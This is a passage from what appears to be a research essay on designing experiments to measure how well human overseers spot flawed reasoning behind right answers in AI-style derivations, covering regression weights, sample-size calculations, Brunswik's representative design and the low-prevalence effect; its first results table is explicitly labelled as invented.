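| $\beta_0$ | How ready people are to call any reasoning sound |
| $\beta_A$ | How closely their verdicts follow the answer |
| $\beta_P$ | How closely their verdicts follow the soundness of the steps |
| $\beta_{AP}$ | Whether they tell sound from flawed steps better when the answer is right (positive) or wrong (negative) |

For a typical participant and problem, sensitivity is $2(\beta_P + \beta_{AP})$ when the answer is right and $2(\beta_P - \beta_{AP})$ when it is wrong. The experiment can therefore separate two explanations for why people approve flawed solutions with right answers. These invented results show the share of solutions whose steps people call sound:

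| Condition and explanation | Flawed, right answer | Sound, right answer | Flawed, wrong answer | Sound, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 24% | 76% | 24% | 76% |
| Certified, a right answer makes people lenient | 42% | 88% | 12% | 58% |
| Certified, people check right answers less | 62% | 76% | 12% | 58% |

In the second row, $\beta_A$ rises from 0 to 0.5 but $\beta_P$ stays at 0.7, so sensitivity is 1.4 whether the answer is right or wrong. In the third row, $\beta_P$ falls to 0.45 and $\beta_{AP}$ is −0.25. Sensitivity is still 1.4 when the answer is wrong, but only 0.4 when it is right.

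The same equation works for fitness for use, where a large $\beta_A$ may be sensible. Comparing the two stated uses would show whether people put more weight on the steps when the model has to handle new problems.

### How many judgments it needs

Sun and colleagues' approval rates for broken solutions, 25.5% with a right answer and 19.7% with a wrong one, give a starting point for the sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large at the 5% significance level, the number of independent judgments in each cell must be about

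$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.255 \times 0.745 + 0.197 \times 0.803)}{(0.255 - 0.197)^2} = 811$$

Here 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. With Sun and colleagues' 585 judgments per cell, the chance is only about 66%, even if every judgment is independent.

They were not fully independent, because each person gave several and each cell covered only 60 solutions. The researchers compared accuracy with Fisher's exact test, which ignores both kinds of repetition. If a cell contains $m$ judgments from each person, and these have a correlation of $r$, the required number grows by a factor of

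$$1 + (m-1)r$$

With three judgments per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.2, and each cell needs about 973 judgments. This figure is cautious for comparing right and wrong answers, because each participant judges both, so a strict grader lowers both rates. It applies more directly to comparisons between conditions, which involve different people. Building all four versions from the same problem keeps differences in difficulty from distorting the comparison.

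The full experiment has 12 cells, with four kinds of solution in each of three conditions. It needs about 973 participants if each one grades three solutions of each kind. Sun and colleagues paid $10 for a task of similar length, so the basic payments would come to just under $10,000.

Testing whether certification changes the effect of the answer means comparing two differences, so it needs roughly twice as many judgments per cell as detecting a single difference of the same size. But certification may have a much larger effect than 6 points. If a certified right answer raised approval of flawed solutions from 20% to 40%, about 80 independent judgments per cell would be enough. A small pilot could show which sample size is realistic.

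### Brunswik's objection

Brunswik would have objected to this experiment because he thought that crossing cues artificially "unties" them. Crossing makes every combination equally common, which removes the correlations that people have learned to rely on, and it can create combinations that never occur in real life. According to Dhami and colleagues, he thought results from such tasks might apply only to "a self-created ivory tower ecology". He also accused psychologists of a double standard, since they worried about sampling people properly but generalised freely from situations they had invented.

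His alternative was representative design, which he used in a study published in 1944. An experimenter followed a student through her daily routine for four weeks, asking her at random moments to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. In the resulting 180 situations, size, distance and appearance varied together as they normally do.

The objection applies strongly here. None of the 237 physics derivations combined a wrong answer with error-free steps, while the crossed experiment would make that combination a quarter of the set. The change also affects how good an overseer looks. If the criterion is whether the steps are free of errors, matching ($G$) for three simple judges would be:

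| Judge | Crossed experiment (cue correlation 0) | Physics derivations (cue correlation 0.81) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows only the answer | 0 | 0.81 |
| Weighs both cues equally | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Follows only the steps | 1 | 1 |

A crossed experiment could therefore make an overseer look much worse than they are at ordinary work.

A representative sample, by contrast, can barely separate the two weights, because its cues are so correlated. At a correlation of 0.81, a study needs about 2.9 times as many judgments to estimate each weight as precisely as it could with uncorrelated cues. At 0.96, the correlation in Imran and Bulathwela's school responses, it needs about 13 times as many. And if one combination of answer and step quality never occurs, no number of judgments can show whether people read the steps differently when the answer is right than when it is wrong.

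The best reply to Brunswik is to run both studies with the same kind of participants. The crossed experiment would estimate the weights, and the representative sample would show how well people judge real outputs. If the weights predict the verdicts in the representative sample, they probably describe how people normally judge. If they don't, the artificial combinations may have changed people's behaviour.

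Brunswik himself accepted compromises. In a 1937 experiment on how people judge faces, he and Reiter combined the features of simplified drawings in every way except the unrealistic ones. Researchers could similarly leave out solutions that pair sound reasoning with a wrong answer. With the other three kinds of solution, they could still test whether people notice a flaw behind a right answer, and whether a right answer makes people more likely to approve flawed steps. They couldn't test whether a wrong answer makes people reject sound reasoning.

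The researchers must also decide what the representative sample should represent. Dhami and colleagues note that Brunswik never fully solved this problem, and that he admitted his 1944 study lacked a precisely defined set of situations. For AI oversight, a good choice would be a random sample of the outputs that an organisation's reviewers receive. Experts would have to label the steps, and the sample would go out of date when the organisation adopted a new model.

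### When flawed reasoning is rare

Crossing the cues also makes flaws unusually common. Half the solutions in the proposed experiment have flawed reasoning, and a quarter combine it with a right answer. That combination appeared in only about 10% of the physics derivations and under 2% of the school responses.

Evidence from visual search suggests that this matters. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people searching pictures for a target miss it more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises later work in which untrained people missed 40% or more of the targets when 10% or fewer of the pictures contained one. Radiologists and baggage screeners also have high miss rates, but their targets may be hard to see as well as rare.

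Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, explains that rarity typically reduces both correct detections and false alarms, which suggests that people demand more evidence before reporting a target and give up searching sooner. A change in the standard of evidence can have a large effect. Suppose a reader with a sensitivity of 2 catches 84% of flawed derivations and wrongly flags 16% of sound ones. If the reader then demands half a standard deviation more evidence, these figures fall to 69% and 7%, and the miss rate nearly doubles, from 16% to 31%, even though the reader's sensitivity hasn't changed.

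An overseer who has read 50 sound derivations in a row may similarly start to skim, or dismiss an odd step as harmless. If so, the crossed experiment would underestimate how many flaws people miss in practice. The effect may be weaker for derivations than for pictures, because some misses in visual search are hasty responses that people correct when they get the chance, and an overseer usually has time to reconsider. People may also do the opposite and start counting minor faults as errors once serious ones become rare.

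The experimenters could test this directly by having two groups check different series of derivations. In one series, one in 20 derivations would reach a right answer through flawed reasoning, and in the other, one in four would. Both series would end with the same flawed derivation, so any difference in how often the groups caught its flaw would measure the effect of rarity.

If researchers relied on naturally occurring cases, they would need about 8,000 judgments at the rate in the physics set, or about 50,000 at the rate in the school responses, to collect 811 judgments of flawed derivations with right answers.

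Organisations have few proven ways to counter the effect. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven changes to the search task, including slowing people down and having them work in pairs. The only change that helped people find more rare targets was adding short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback, but it also increased false alarms. An organisation could similarly try giving reviewers an occasional batch of derivations with known flaws and telling them what they missed. The batches should include many kinds of flaw, because practice with one kind of target may not help people find another.

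### What each design can identify

Another option is to remove parts of an AI system's output one at a time, which *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) recommends for finding out which cues help people most. A study of oversight could show one group the answer and the full trace, another only the trace, and another only the answer. This would show what each part contributes to people's accuracy with a real system. It would show how they judge a right answer with bad reasoning only if the outputs included enough such cases.

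| Design | What it can identify | What it can't identify |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on existing ratings | Which features go with higher ratings | Whether those features caused the ratings, or deserved their weight |
| Removing one cue at a time | How much each cue helps people with a given system | How people weigh cues that conflict |
| Crossed experiment | The effect of the answer and the effect of the steps | How well people judge ordinary outputs |
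| Changing only the certified answer | The effect of the supplied answer on the same derivation | How much weight people give to the steps |
| Representative sample | Achievement on real outputs | Separate weights when the cues almost always agree |
| Varying how common flaws are | The effect of rarity on missed flaws | Why people missed a particular flaw |

Researchers with a small budget could start with the certified condition and the three more natural kinds of solution. With 811 judgments per cell and each person judging three solutions of each kind, they would need about 270 people before correcting for repeated judgments. This smaller study would test whether overseers who know an answer is right still notice when the steps don't support it.
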